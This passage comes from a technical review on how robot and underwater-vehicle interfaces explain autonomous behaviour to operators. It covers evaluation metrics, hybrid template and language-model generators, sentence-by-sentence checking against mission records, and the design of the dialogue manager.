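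- precision = correct details ÷ all details mentioned
- accuracy = (correct details + ordinary words) ÷ all words

A "detail" is a word from a prepared list covering positions, states and decisions, and it counts as correct if it appears in the vehicle's record. Suppose the record gives the speed as fast, the heading as northeast, the next point as point6 and the behaviour as loitering. The model writes, "The vehicle is loitering at moderate speed towards point6 with a northeast heading." Three of the four details are correct and "moderate" is wrong, so precision is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Accuracy also counts the sentence's nine ordinary words as correct, so across all 13 words it is (3 + 9) ÷ 13 = 0.92.

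Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an operator can rely on a message. Adding "Please let me know if you have any further questions" would raise accuracy to 0.96 without correcting the speed. Precision is more informative. A precision of 0.9 means that about one detail in ten does not match the record. If errors were independent, about two-thirds of messages with four details would be entirely correct.

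That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the measure can penalise good answers. When an operator asks what would happen if the vehicle were recalled, the answer has to mention states that are not in the current record. The measure can also give too much credit, because it ignores what the matching words describe. One training record lists no obstacle and another vessel that is "very far" away, so a message that placed an obstacle "very far" away would get credit for those words. Neither measure detects when an explanation leaves out a reason.

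#### The preference study

The team also asked people from the robotics industry and universities which explanations they preferred. In each of three scenarios, participants saw a map, a summary of events, a question and three possible answers. They were not told that two of the answers came from templates written by experts and the third from a language model. Participants could also choose all of the answers or none.

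Templates received 70% of the choices and the model's text received 15%. Another 13% of the choices were for all of the answers, and under 2% were for none of them. These percentages fit a total of 60 choices, with 42 for a template and 9 for the model's text.

Gavriilidis and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because two of the three answers were templates. People choosing at random would have picked a template about 34 times out of 51, compared with the actual 42. The result still favours templates, but by far less than 70% against 15% suggests. The model was also trained on text by GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the experts had not chosen its style. A fairer test would offer one answer of each kind, with the same content and similar length.

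### What newer models get right

Models have improved since then, but how much an operator can rely on them depends heavily on the data they describe. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, tested models on five kinds of structured data. They cite a 2024 study of the same data by Kasner and Dušek, which found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the texts from several 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the average number of errors per text, as counted by another model, GPT-5.1, for three newer models that had no training for the task.

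| Data | Average length in tokens (word pieces) | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 32 billion | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an entity | 122 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Ice hockey game | 335 | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Phone specifications | 1,280 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Weather forecast | 3,294 | 6.10 | 2.53 | 0.76 |
| Chart data | 3,742 | 2.11 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

Short records are generally easier to put into words, though length is not the only factor. The vehicle records from 2024 are about as long as the entity descriptions, which were the easiest data for GPT-4.1. A log of a whole mission is more like the weather data, where readings repeat over time and the text has to summarise them.

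Training a model on the wrong examples can increase its errors. When Song and colleagues trained the smallest model on 40,000 short, general-knowledge examples, its errors on weather data rose from 6.10 to 16.66 per text. When they trained it instead on simplified pieces of the weather records, with text from a larger model, it made 2.01 errors per text. A builder who trains a model on short status messages should therefore test it separately on long logs.

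Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, recommend using language models to write summaries and fault hypotheses for operators to review, but not to control the underwater vehicle. They work at NATO's maritime research centre, and the paper draws on their experience without reporting an experiment. In their main example of an ambiguous fault, a payload program restarts, the acoustic link gets worse, and the sonar that measures speed over the seabed sometimes loses contact. Each problem may be manageable, but the operator needs to know which came first. Current models are weak at reasoning about time and cause, especially when reports arrive late or out of order. Words such as "because", "after" and "then" in generated text therefore need at least as much checking as numbers.

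### Combining the two

A hybrid system uses conventional software to decide what is true and a language model to write some of the text. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) built one for a home-assistance robot. Each part of the robot has its own explainer. The speech explainer uses a template, the navigation explainer gives filtered logs to a language model, and the explainer for asking people for help uses a causal model, then a language model to reword the findings. A selector chooses one explainer for each question. If a part of the robot has failed, the selector chooses that part's explainer.

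The team recorded the robot in 60 runs covering 20 situations, such as a blocked path or a person refusing to help, and asked three questions about each run. They compared their system with two alternatives that had the same information.

| | One selected explainer | All explainers, merged by a language model | One language model reading all the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the real cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
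| Included a false statement | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Gave the cause with nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 10.05 s | 7.86 s |

The merged version found the cause almost as often as HEXAR but added false statements far more often. In one situation the robot could not drive because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR and the merged version both gave that reason, but the merged version falsely added that the robot's plan had been wrong. That answer would have led an operator to look for a planning fault that did not exist.

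Three members of the team judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them. All the versions used the same 14-billion-parameter model, so a stronger model might narrow the gap. The result still supports choosing the content before a language model writes the answer.

#### Facts from an ontology

Another hybrid starts from an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. Software can store facts in this vocabulary and draw conclusions from them. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) used an ontology to compare different runs of a task in which a person and a robot inspect 12 metal cases for computer drives.

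The software records each run's duration, number of tasks and cost. It then applies rules to infer, for example, that one run was faster than another or that a run was unusual. An existing algorithm turns the relevant facts into text at one of three levels of detail. The text is accurate but clumsy, with phrases like "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". Finally, a language model with 20 billion parameters is prompted to shorten and simplify the text while keeping its meaning. In the paper's example, the result begins "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y", followed by the figures for each run.

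The team recorded 18 runs and compared every pair, which gave 153 explanations at each level of detail.

| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Reading ease before | Reading ease after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 18.7 | 87 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 741.7 | 104.7 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,788.6 | 131.8 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

The Flesch score measures reading ease and is higher for text with shorter words and sentences. When the team asked the model to shorten its answers again, answers at the most detailed setting fell from about 121 words to 61, with little change in their Flesch score.

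The similarity score is weak evidence that the model preserved the meaning. It compares how often words appear in the two texts, ignoring common words such as "and". If the model swapped the durations of Plan X and Plan Y, the word counts and the score would not change. The score could also fall if the model correctly removed repetition.

The short text can be accurate and still explain little. In the example, one plan "costs 0" and the other 3. Cost in this task is the number of cases the robot was unsure about and left for the person to check. "The robot needed help with three cases" would be much more useful, but the language model could not have written it from the text it received. A builder should store a plain-language definition with each term in the ontology and pass it to the model.

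Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also report one bad failure, in which the model turned a 4,876-word narrative into 941 words of bullet points that were harder to read than the original. A length limit would have caught it. Answers took roughly 10 to 20 seconds, which is slow for live supervision, and the team has not yet tested the explanations on users.

Giving a language model correct facts does not guarantee that it will use them. Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, had language models judge whether an underwater vehicle could carry out a mission, with and without a list of the mission's requirements from an ontology. One vehicle could do the inspection but lacked the arm needed for a second task. GPT-OSS judged this correctly in all five runs with the list and in two of five without it. Qwen2.5 was correct in only one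 of five runs with the list. When the vehicle could do everything, Llama 3 was correct in three of five runs with the list and in all five without it. Ellis and colleagues note that models without the list tended to be overconfident, which happens to be correct when the vehicle is capable.

#### A language model that writes the program

A builder can also use language models only during development. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had a group of language-model agents design, write and test an ordinary Python program that turns facts into sentences. The programs averaged 168 lines and ran without a language model. The one written by GPT-4.1 produced text for a standard test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, took 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor.

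Experts found no invented facts in 100 of the program's texts, but they found major inventions in 5% of Llama's texts and minor ones in 7%. The program and Llama each left something out in 6% of their texts. Finding no invented facts in 100 texts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and an automated judge found unsupported facts in 2.9% of the program's texts on the full test set.

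This approach suits customers who want fixed wording, because engineers can read and correct the program. When shown a highlighted word in a text, two engineers found the line of code responsible in 9.6 seconds on average. They fixed almost all omissions in under five minutes each. However, some of the programs failed when dates appeared in a new format, so a builder still has to test them on every format the vehicle's software can produce.

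### Checking each sentence against the record

When a language model writes during a mission, the interface can check each sentence before the operator sees it. *Simulate, Record, Verify* (Eum, Sun and Park, 2026) describes a procedure that would carry over to vehicles, although its data came from a simulated human tongue. For each simulated shape, the researchers stored a record of 53 facts, generated template questions and answers from it, and had a language model reword them. A checker then used a list of permitted phrases for each fact to recover the facts from the new wording and compared them with the record.

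In English, 87.2% of the reworded texts passed the first time. The model rewrote those that failed, and after two rounds about 8% kept their template wording. When the team deliberately inserted errors, the checker caught over 96.9% of them.

For a vehicle, the procedure could work like this:

1. Save the record behind the answer: the chosen reasons, their likelihoods, the relevant values with units, and the time of the vehicle's last report.
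2. Fill a template from that record, so that a safe answer exists before the model writes anything.
3. Have the language model reword the template, without access to any other data.
4. Extract every name, number, unit, place, behaviour, negation and confidence level from the new sentence, along with every claim that one thing caused or preceded another.
5. Look for each extracted fact in the record, which catches inventions. Then look for each required fact in the sentence, which catches omissions.
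6. If anything fails, let the model try again once or twice, then send the template.

Suppose the record lists a GPS fix (55%) and a move to the safe depth of 5 metres (45%) as candidate reasons for the spiral. A check that only looks for a generated sentence's words and numbers in the record would miss some serious errors.

| Model's sentence | Problem | Simple word check | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
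| "It may be moving to its safe depth of 15 metres." | Wrong number, missing reason | Rejects | Rejects |
| "The vehicle is taking a GPS fix." | Missing reason and confidence | Accepts | Rejects |
| "It is moving to its safe depth because of the GPS fix." | Invented cause | Accepts | Rejects |
| "It may be taking a GPS fix or moving to its safe depth of 16.4 feet (medium confidence for both)." | None | Rejects | Accepts, if it converts units |

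*STAGE* (2026) uses a check similar to the simple one to confirm that generated values appear in a source table. By design, the check does not handle paraphrases, unit conversions, arithmetic or different date formats. In an operator's interface, wrongly rejecting a good sentence does little harm because the template replaces it, so a builder can use a strict check.

Even the full check lets some errors through. If a model made a mistake in 10% of its sentences and the checker missed 3% of those, about three faulty sentences in every thousand would reach the operator. The true number could be higher, because natural mistakes may be subtler than deliberately inserted ones. A second language model is a doubtful replacement for the checker. The GPT-5.1 judge in Song and colleagues' study ranked systems much as people did, but that doesn't show it can reliably approve a single sentence.

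The record can also be wrong or out of date. If the vehicle last reported ten minutes ago, the answer should include the time of that report. If the record contains no reason, the interface should state that. When the record is a language model's own stated reasoning, the check shows only that two pieces of generated text agree.

A failed check is useful to developers, so the software should log the rejected sentence with its record. Repeated failures on one phrase may mean that the list of permitted phrases is too short. For urgent messages, the interface should send the template immediately, without rewording it.

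### Wording confidence

The language model should not be able to change a confidence level, just as it should not be able to change a number. If it shortens "this could be a GPS fix" to "this is a GPS fix", it removes the uncertainty, even though every remaining word is in the record. The explanation generator should calculate the confidence level for each reason and attach it to that reason.

Weather forecasters often use words such as "likely" and "probable". Chiyah Garcia and colleagues heard informally from users that these words may reduce confidence in the system, and concluded that they may not suit critical, high-risk work. Informal feedback is weak evidence, and lower confidence is sometimes the right response to an uncertain answer. A fixed label such as "medium confidence" is easier to check and means the same thing each time. Whatever wording it uses, the interface should not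 omit uncertainty to seem more reliable.

Likelihood labels need to be narrower than MIRIAM's or come with the percentage. MIRIAM's "medium" covers 40% to 80%, so a reason that is probably wrong can have the same label as one that is probably right. But operators may take an exact percentage, such as 55%, as a measured rate. Until a builder has compared the likelihoods with what vehicles did, it is safer to show the order of the reasons and the evidence for them: "Most likely a GPS fix, because the vehicle is near Survey0. It could also be moving to its safe depth." When the likelihood level changes, the message should include the new evidence, such as the vehicle's arrival at Survey0, so the operator can judge whether it justifies the change.

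## Running the conversation with the operator

The dialogue manager tracks the conversation and the vehicle's mission, and decides what the interface should do next. It needs to track both because operators leave words out, change the subject and dispute answers, and the vehicle continues its mission while they type. Without this context, the interface could give a true, clear answer to the wrong question.

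*Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) separates tracking the dialogue state from the *dialogue policy*. The dialogue state covers everything the user has asked for so far, not only the latest sentence. The policy chooses the next *dialogue act*, a move such as giving information, asking what the user meant or confirming a request.

A system can confirm its understanding explicitly, by asking the operator whether it is right, or implicitly, by repeating it in the reply, as in "auv1's battery is at 62%". Explicit confirmation makes misunderstandings easier to correct but is slow and awkward. Jurafsky and Martin describe speech systems that choose by confidence, rejecting input they are very unsure of and confirming explicitly when fairly unsure, implicitly when confident, and not at all when almost certain.

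In an operator's interface, the consequences of a misunderstanding matter as much as the system's confidence in its interpretation. If the reply names the vehicle, a misread question wastes only a few seconds, so implicit confirmation is enough. Misreading an instruction as an order to abandon a mission could waste a day at sea, so the interface should ask the operator to confirm before passing the order on, unless a delay would be more dangerous than a mistaken stop.

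### Four kinds of dialogue manager

A *finite-state* manager follows a fixed diagram. It might ask which vehicle the operator means, then ask what they want to know, then answer. Operators cannot skip ahead or ask anything not in the diagram.

A *slot-filling* manager works like a form whose blanks the operator can fill in any order. A form for questions might have slots for the vehicle, the kind of question and the event. "Why is auv1 spiralling up?" fills all three. "Why did it do that?" fills only the kind of question, so the manager has to take the vehicle and event from earlier turns or ask for them. Jurafsky and Martin trace this design, which dominated commercial systems for over 30 years, to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977.

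A *probabilistic* manager assigns a probability to each thing the operator might mean. Suppose an operator asks "When will it finish?", and the manager estimates a 60% chance that "it" is the vehicle's climb and a 40% chance that it is the survey. If a wrong answer costs the operator 20 seconds and a clarifying question costs 5, then

expected cost of answering = 0.4 × 20 = 8 seconds

and the manager should ask. If it were 90% sure, answering would cost 2 seconds on average, so it should answer. With these costs, the balance tips when the chance of being wrong is 25%. The full method, a partially observable Markov decision process, also takes into account how each move affects later turns. Researchers applied it to small slot-filling tasks.

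A *language-model* manager may produce a reply, or a query to the mission database, directly from the text of the conversation, without keeping any separate state.

| Manager | Control over replies | Coverage | Ease of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state | Complete | Only the paths in the diagram | A team can test every path |
| Slot-filling | High | Known kinds of question, in any order | A team can test each form with many combinations of slots |
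| Probabilistic | Designers set the costs, and the software chooses the move | Known kinds of question, including unclear ones | Needs many simulated conversations |
| Language-model | Low | Almost any wording | A team can only sample conversations, and must repeat the tests when the model changes |

*Latent-IM* (2026) cites studies in which language models, though fluent, did too little to check and repair understanding and answered ambiguous questions too early. Models can also mishandle a user's change of mind. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models on recorded conversations about tasks such as making bookings. When a user replaced one value with another, both values kept influencing what the model did. Four turns after the change, four of the eight models depended more on the part of the conversation where the old value appeared than on the part with the new one.

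An operator who asks about auv1, switches to auv2 and a few turns later asks for "the battery level" could therefore get the wrong vehicle's figure. Models can also leave out a detail altogether. Dokme and Heck counted 687 details missing from one small model's database queries. In 197 of these cases, their measurements indicated that the model had the information needed to include the detail.

Their remedy uses signals inside the model to edit its queries before they run. Across five models, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 31.8% to 62.1%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 27.2% to 37.1%, so most tasks still failed. The largest models they tested, with about 70 billion parameters, resolved conflicting values far better than the smallest, so the strongest current models probably do better too. Teams that use a model through a company's online service cannot use this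 remedy because they cannot read the model's internal signals.

A simpler protection is to store the current vehicle, question and event in ordinary software, and use the language model only to interpret the operator's words. *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) describes one such industrial design, in which a dialogue manager processes commands to update a stack of topics, so the conversation can return to an unfinished topic after an interruption. Finite-state diagrams are also being used again as a framework around language models. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) uses one to move a model through checking that a question is relevant, estimating confidence, retrieving information and answering.

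When a system combines stored state and rules with a language model, a team can test the state and rules thoroughly, and test the model on the narrower job of turning sentences into forms. The model can still fill in a form incorrectly, so replies should name the vehicle and event they are about.

### How MIRIAM handles a conversation

MIRIAM uses a rule-based dialogue manager and sentence templates because the project's funders wanted regular wording. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes a manager that chooses a dialogue act for each question, such as giving information or asking for clarification, and passes that act to the templates.

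In a sample conversation, MIRIAM first offers an overview of the mission. The operator accepts and learns that the mission has three objectives: one area to survey and two items to revisit. MIRIAM then reports, unprompted, that the vehicle is on its way to Survey0 and later that it has arrived. When the operator asks for the estimated time of retrieval, MIRIAM answers 58 minutes.

MIRIAM can interpret questions that depend on earlier ones. In an example from *MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2017), an operator asks where Survey0 is and then what time "it" finished, and the program replaces "it" with Survey0. If the operator asks "What about vehicle1?", the program treats this as the same kind of question about vehicle1.

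"What about Survey1?" would be harder to handle after a battery question, because a survey has no battery. A slot-filling manager can detect the mismatch by checking whether the new name fits the old question. It should then ask what the operator wants to know about Survey1.

Robb and colleagues give the example reply "The battery level is 62 percent". It doesn't name the vehicle, so if the program had picked the wrong one, the operator would have no way to notice. Adding the vehicle's name to the template would fix this.

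Hastie and colleagues report that MIRIAM warns the operator, unprompted, about vehicle faults, critical battery levels and changes of objective. It ranks messages by importance and pins the critical ones so they stay on screen. In the sample conversation, MIRIAM warns that the battery has fallen below 50%, and the operator asks for a reminder to have maintenance check it. MIRIAM confirms by repeating the request.

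MIRIAM's dialogue manager does not include the vehicle's plan. Robb and colleagues contrast this with WITAS, an earlier system for aircraft, whose dialogue manager did include it. This allowed complex conversations about control but tied WITAS to one system. MIRIAM gets its information through a software interface, so it works with any vehicle that runs the same autonomy software, but it has only the information that interface reports.

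Sixteen developers and engineers tried MIRIAM in a study that also measured situation awareness. It answered 78.8% of their questions appropriately, or 86.4% excluding misspelled questions and those outside its subject. The other failures occurred because the hand-written rules did not cover the participant's wording. One participant said it is hard to think of another way to phrase a question once it is in your mind. Another asked what a "general electric fault" was, and MIRIAM could not explain its own warning. The team later added definitions.

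A language model would probably recognize more of those wordings, and it could be used for this without also writing the replies. With or without one, a builder should log the unanswered questions, because they show which wordings and subjects the interface lacks.

### Rules for a conversation about reasons

Explaining a decision to an operator usually takes longer than reporting a battery level, because people ask follow-up questions and disagree. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents rules for these conversations, derived from transcripts of 398 explanation dialogues. Of these, 118 came from interviews by journalists, 85 from chatbot conversations, 50 from Reddit question-and-answer sessions and 145 from Supreme Court transcripts.

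The team labelled each piece of a transcript, for example as a "why" question, an explanation or a counterargument. They then grouped the labels and studied which tended to follow which. The resulting protocol is a finite-state diagram with a questioner and an explainer. In simplified form:

| State of the conversation | Possible next moves |
|---|---|
| The questioner has asked something | The explainer answers, or asks what the question means |
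| The explainer has given an explanation | The questioner accepts it, asks a follow-up or disputes it |
| The questioner has accepted | The explainer acknowledges this, the questioner asks more, or the conversation ends |
| The questioner has disputed a point | The explainer agrees or gives a counterargument |
| The explainer has responded to the dispute | The explainer explains further, or the argument ends |

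The explainer can also start the conversation, as an interface needs to when it reports a fault. An argument can arise during an explanation, which can then resume. Arguments occurred in every type of human conversation except the Reddit sessions, but they were rare in the chatbot conversations. About two-thirds of the dialogues came from courts and interviews, where challenging people is part of the work, and none came from a control room. Operators may argue less than people in those settings, although they have more reason to argue than someone using a shopping chatbot.

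To test the protocol, the team had 14 people play the computer version of *Ticket to Ride*, a board game about building railway routes. Software predicted what each player's opponent planned to do, partly by tracking where the opponent looked, and the player could discuss the predictions in a chat window. A hidden person worded the software's replies, following the protocol. Of the 101 resulting dialogues, 96 fitted the diagram.

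That is a good fit, but half of each conversation was almost certain to match because the hidden person was following the same diagram. The result shows that 14 players mostly made moves that fit the protocol, but not that they understood the predictions better than they would have with a simple question-and-answer window. In the five dialogues that did not fit, moves overlapped, such as when a player asked a question and began to argue before getting an answer. Overlaps are likely to be more common in a control room, where warnings can arrive in the middle of a question.

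In one game conversation, the software predicts that the opponent will build towards Houston. The player objects that the opponent is going to El Paso, and the software agrees because the opponent is now looking at El Paso. The diagram allows the explainer to agree or disagree but has no rule for choosing between them. A builder has to add a rule that the software checks the claim against the record and concedes only if the record supports it. The protocol also has no separate move for withdrawing an earlier explanation that nobody has disputed.

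#### A later dialogue game

*Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* (Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues, 2024) presents a dialogue game with a more detailed memory. The game explains programs that sort things into classes, such as styles of beer. A user can ask why the program chose a class, why it did not choose another, what a term means, which numbers a word like "high" stands for, or whether there is a different explanation.

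The dialogue state includes one list of every explanation the user has received and another of only those the user has not rejected. If the user asks for an alternative, the old explanation leaves the second list but stays in the first. An operator's interface needs the same distinction, because an operator who has received an explanation may not have accepted it. Other lists track which terms the user can still ask about.

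The 60 recorded conversations averaged 14 moves. Users asked for explanations in 57 of them, making 331 requests in total. They asked for an alternative to nearly half of the 76 "why not?" explanations, which is a good reason to keep more than one answer available.

The comments showed that the program's memory of the conversation was too narrow. After discussing a different beer style, one user could no longer ask what "low bitterness" meant for the original one, because the program offered details only for the latest explanation. Another felt stuck after a "why not?" answer and wanted to return to earlier points. An operator's interface should let operators ask about any past answer.

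Almost all users accepted the program's classification, but it was correct in every example, so the study cannot show whether the game would help someone reject a wrong one. In the game, a dissatisfied user can get another explanation but cannot give the program a fact it lacks. Operators often have such facts, so an interface for them also needs Madumal and colleagues' argument moves.

*Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) extends Madumal and colleagues' protocol with three kinds of follow-up. A user can ask for something that adds to an explanation, replaces it or checks it by another method. For the spiralling vehicle, a check might compare the GPS explanation with the depth readings. In a test of a loan chatbot with 54 people, the group that could ask follow-ups rated its explanations more favourably overall and spent longer, about 18 minutes against 13. The follow-ups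 in the test added a written description to each explanation, so clearer text may account for some of the benefit.

These rules govern only the dialogue manager, not the components that interpret the question and find the answer. Even a perfect protocol helps little when a question contains a false assumption, such as "Why is auv1 taking a GPS fix?" when auv1 is actually avoiding an obstacle. The manager has to check the assumption against the mission data before it requests reasons, and few existing systems do this.

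### One conversation, turn by turn

The following invented conversation about the underwater vehicle contains a misunderstood question, a challenge and a correction. The ban on GPS fixes during the transit to Point0 comes from the example by Chiyah Garcia and colleagues.

| Time | What happens | The interface's reply | Dialogue state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The operator asks why auv1 is spiralling up | It may be taking a GPS fix at the start of Survey0 or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres (medium confidence for both) | Subject: the climb. Open: which reason is right |
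| 10:01 | The operator asks, "When will it finish?", meaning the climb | Survey0 should finish at 11:10 | Subject: Survey0 (a mistake). Open: which reason is right |
| 10:01 | The operator explains that they meant the climb | auv1 should reach 5 metres at about 10:04, and will continue to the surface if it is taking a GPS fix | Subject: the climb. Withdrawn: the answer about Survey0. Open: which reason is right |
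| 10:02 | The operator objects that the rules forbid a GPS fix in transit | That rule covers the transit to Point0. auv1 is on its way to Survey0, where a fix is allowed | Challenge answered, but not yet accepted. Open: which reason is right |
| 10:06 | auv1 reports a steady depth of 5 metres | auv1 was moving to its safe depth (high confidence), because it has stopped climbing at 5 metres | Answer: safe depth, based on the 10:06 report. Open: nothing |
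| 10:10 | auv1 reports that it has surfaced and updated its position | Correction to the 10:06 answer: auv1 was climbing to take a GPS fix. It paused at 5 metres before surfacing | Answer: GPS fix, based on the 10:10 report. Replaced: the 10:06 answer. Open: has the operator seen the correction? |

The manager misread "it" because Survey0 was the last thing mentioned in its reply, apart from a depth. The operator noticed the mistake immediately because the answer included the name "Survey0". "At 11:10" alone would have sounded like a very slow climb, and an operator who believed it might have suspected a fault.

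When the operator objects, the manager looks up the rule and finds that it does not apply. It leaves the original question open, because rejecting the operator's argument does not prove that the vehicle is taking a GPS fix. The state also records that the operator has not accepted the reply. If the operator asks about the rule again, the interface should show it in full, since repeating the same sentence is unlikely to help.

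The mistake at 10:06 is more serious. A pause at 5 metres fit both reasons, but the software treated it as decisive and closed the question. The manager could recover only because it had stored the evidence next to the answer. When the next report contradicted that evidence, a simple search found the answer that needed correcting. With only a chat log, a person or a language model would have had to do that search.

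The correction includes the answer it replaces and the new evidence. Specialists can feel less sure of their understanding after a reason changes, but leaving a wrong answer on the screen would be worse. If the operator sent an instruction after 10:06, the interface should also offer them a chance to reconsider it.

### When to speak without being asked

An interface that only answers questions will not report a fault until the operator asks. But every unprompted message takes the operator's attention from something else. In Robb and colleagues' study, five of the 16 participants commented favourably on MIRIAM's notifications, and two thought there was sometimes too much information. One of those two liked the fault alerts but found some of them wordy and some status updates too frequent. Robb and colleagues also note that researchers have observed mental overload from chat windows in military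 training.

The participant who complained about the frequency of updates suspected that the sped-up simulation was the cause. The mission ran at eight times normal speed, so two updates that would normally be five minutes apart arrived within 38 seconds. MIRIAM's update frequency may be acceptable for a single vehicle at normal speed, but an operator with eight vehicles, each reporting every five minutes, would get messages as often as the participant did.

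These comments come from a few engineers who had no other tasks at the time, so they cannot establish how many messages an operator can handle. They do suggest treating warnings and progress reports differently. A cautious starting point is to handle each message according to its purpose, though a team would need to test this with its own operators.

| Message | Example | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
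| Needs action soon | The battery will not last until the recovery point | Interrupt at once and pin the message until the operator acknowledges it |
| Corrects an earlier answer | The climb was for a GPS fix | At once if the operator may be acting on the old answer, otherwise at the next pause |
| Settles an open question | auv1 has reached Survey0, so the reason is now clear | In the chat at the next pause, with a reminder of the question |
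| Reports routine progress | auv1 has finished 20% of Survey0 | On the chart or status display, with no alert |

A pause can be just the moment after the operator sends a message or finishes a command. The system should combine alerts that share a cause into one message. If a power fault stops the sonar, modem and camera, the message should report the power fault first.

Unprompted messages also complicate the dialogue state. Suppose the operator is typing "When will it finish?" about auv1's survey, and a warning about auv2 appears just before they press Enter. A dialogue manager that links "it" to the latest message will answer about auv2. The manager should instead interpret "it" using the messages that were on screen when the operator began typing, and ask which vehicle they mean if that is still unclear.

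### When the system needs help

Sometimes the system, rather than the operator, has to ask the questions. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied how a robot should describe a problem to a non-specialist. In their simulation, a problem stopped a robot from moving an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Participants had to identify the cause and suggest a solution. One group received no explanation, and the others each received one of four kinds.

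| What the explanation contains | Example for a hidden object |
|---|---|
| The failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| The failed action and its cause | The robot could not find the object because something is hiding it |
| The last successful action and the failed one | The robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object |
| All three | The robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object, because something is hiding it |

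Explanations with all three worked best for both identifying the failure and finding a solution. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier paper in this line of research, found that stating the cause helped people choose the right remedy more often than naming only the failed action or giving no explanation. The cause matters because a robot that cannot pick up a carton looks much the same whether the carton is out of reach, hidden or undetected by its software, and each problem needs a different remedy.

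Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write such explanations from the robot's state. In a second study, set in an office the network had not been trained on, its explanations were as effective as the hand-written ones. The same type of network generated the *Frogger* explanations, but here the explanations have to identify the actual fault.

The study covered failures that ordinary people could understand and fix, and it assumed that the robot's plan was sound. A tangled propeller or a corrupted map is harder to understand and fix. The cause also has to be identified before an interface can state it. If the cause is uncertain, the request should list the possible causes and how to tell them apart.

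When the robot knows the remedy, which Das and colleagues did not assume, it should ask for it directly. They cite research by Ross Knepper and colleagues, who found that robots' requests for help succeeded when they were specific and told people what to do. For an underwater vehicle, a good request might be: "auv1 finished Survey0 but cannot start Survey1, because another vehicle's exclusion zone covers it. Wait 20 minutes, or assign Survey1 to auv2?" This request adds a choice to the three parts that worked best for the robot. The dialogue manager should store it as an open question, along with what the vehicle will do if nobody answers.

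In remote assistance for driverless cars, a person gives a stopped car guidance, and the car's own software carries it out. The assistant needs the reason for the stop, and the kitchen study suggests adding what the car had just done. The assistant can also check an explanation such as "Stopped while changing lanes, because a stopped vehicle is blocking the way" against the camera images. If the lane is empty, the car is reacting to a vehicle that is not there, and the assistant should not simply tell it to wait. This extends the study's finding from a kitchen to a road, where the person is remote and traffic may be building up behind the car, so a builder would need to test whether the extra words are worth the seconds it takes to read them.

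Operators can also answer some questions before launch, when they have more time. *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot under development that helps operators specify missions, explains the resulting plans and lets them explore alternatives. A tool like this could ask in advance whether a vehicle may skip a survey if its battery runs low. If the dialogue manager stores the answer, the vehicle will not have to ask over a slow acoustic link during the mission.

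## Working out what the operator already knows

To leave out what an operator already knows, the system must estimate that knowledge. It keeps the estimate in a user model, along with what the operator needs and can attend to. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expected that the best balance between giving every possible reason and giving only the well-supported ones would depend on the operator's expertise.

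### Expertise is not one scale

Many designs rank people on a single scale from novice to expert. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that such a scale leaves out too much. It cites medical practitioners who wanted an introduction to AI but already knew, from other clinical technology, that a model's output would not be perfect. The paper separates formal knowledge (theory), instrumental knowledge (how to use tools) and personal knowledge (lived experience). A person may have any of these about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the setting in which they use the system.

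A similar division gives four subjects to track for an operator of underwater vehicles. The table shows two invented operators. One has spent years mapping the seabed from crewed ships and has watched today's mission since launch. The other helped write the vehicle's autonomy software and has just taken over the shift.

| Knowledge of | Example | Surveyor | Software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain | Why a survey needs an accurate position | Expert | Novice |
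| This vehicle | That it climbs in a spiral and surfaces before a survey | Novice | Expert |
| AI methods | What a planner or a trained model tends to get wrong | Novice | Expert |
| The current mission | That auv1 took over Survey0 an hour ago | Expert | Novice |

A single scale would rate both the surveyor and the engineer as "intermediate", and an intermediate answer to "Why is it spiralling up?" might not help either of them. The surveyor may not know that this vehicle normally climbs in a spiral. The engineer knows that, but doesn't know that a survey is about to start.

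Operators who know the vehicle well still need explanations. According to *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, an experienced operator who receives no explanation can think of several reasons for each change in behaviour and needs to know which one applies. A beginner may not know that any harmless reason exists.

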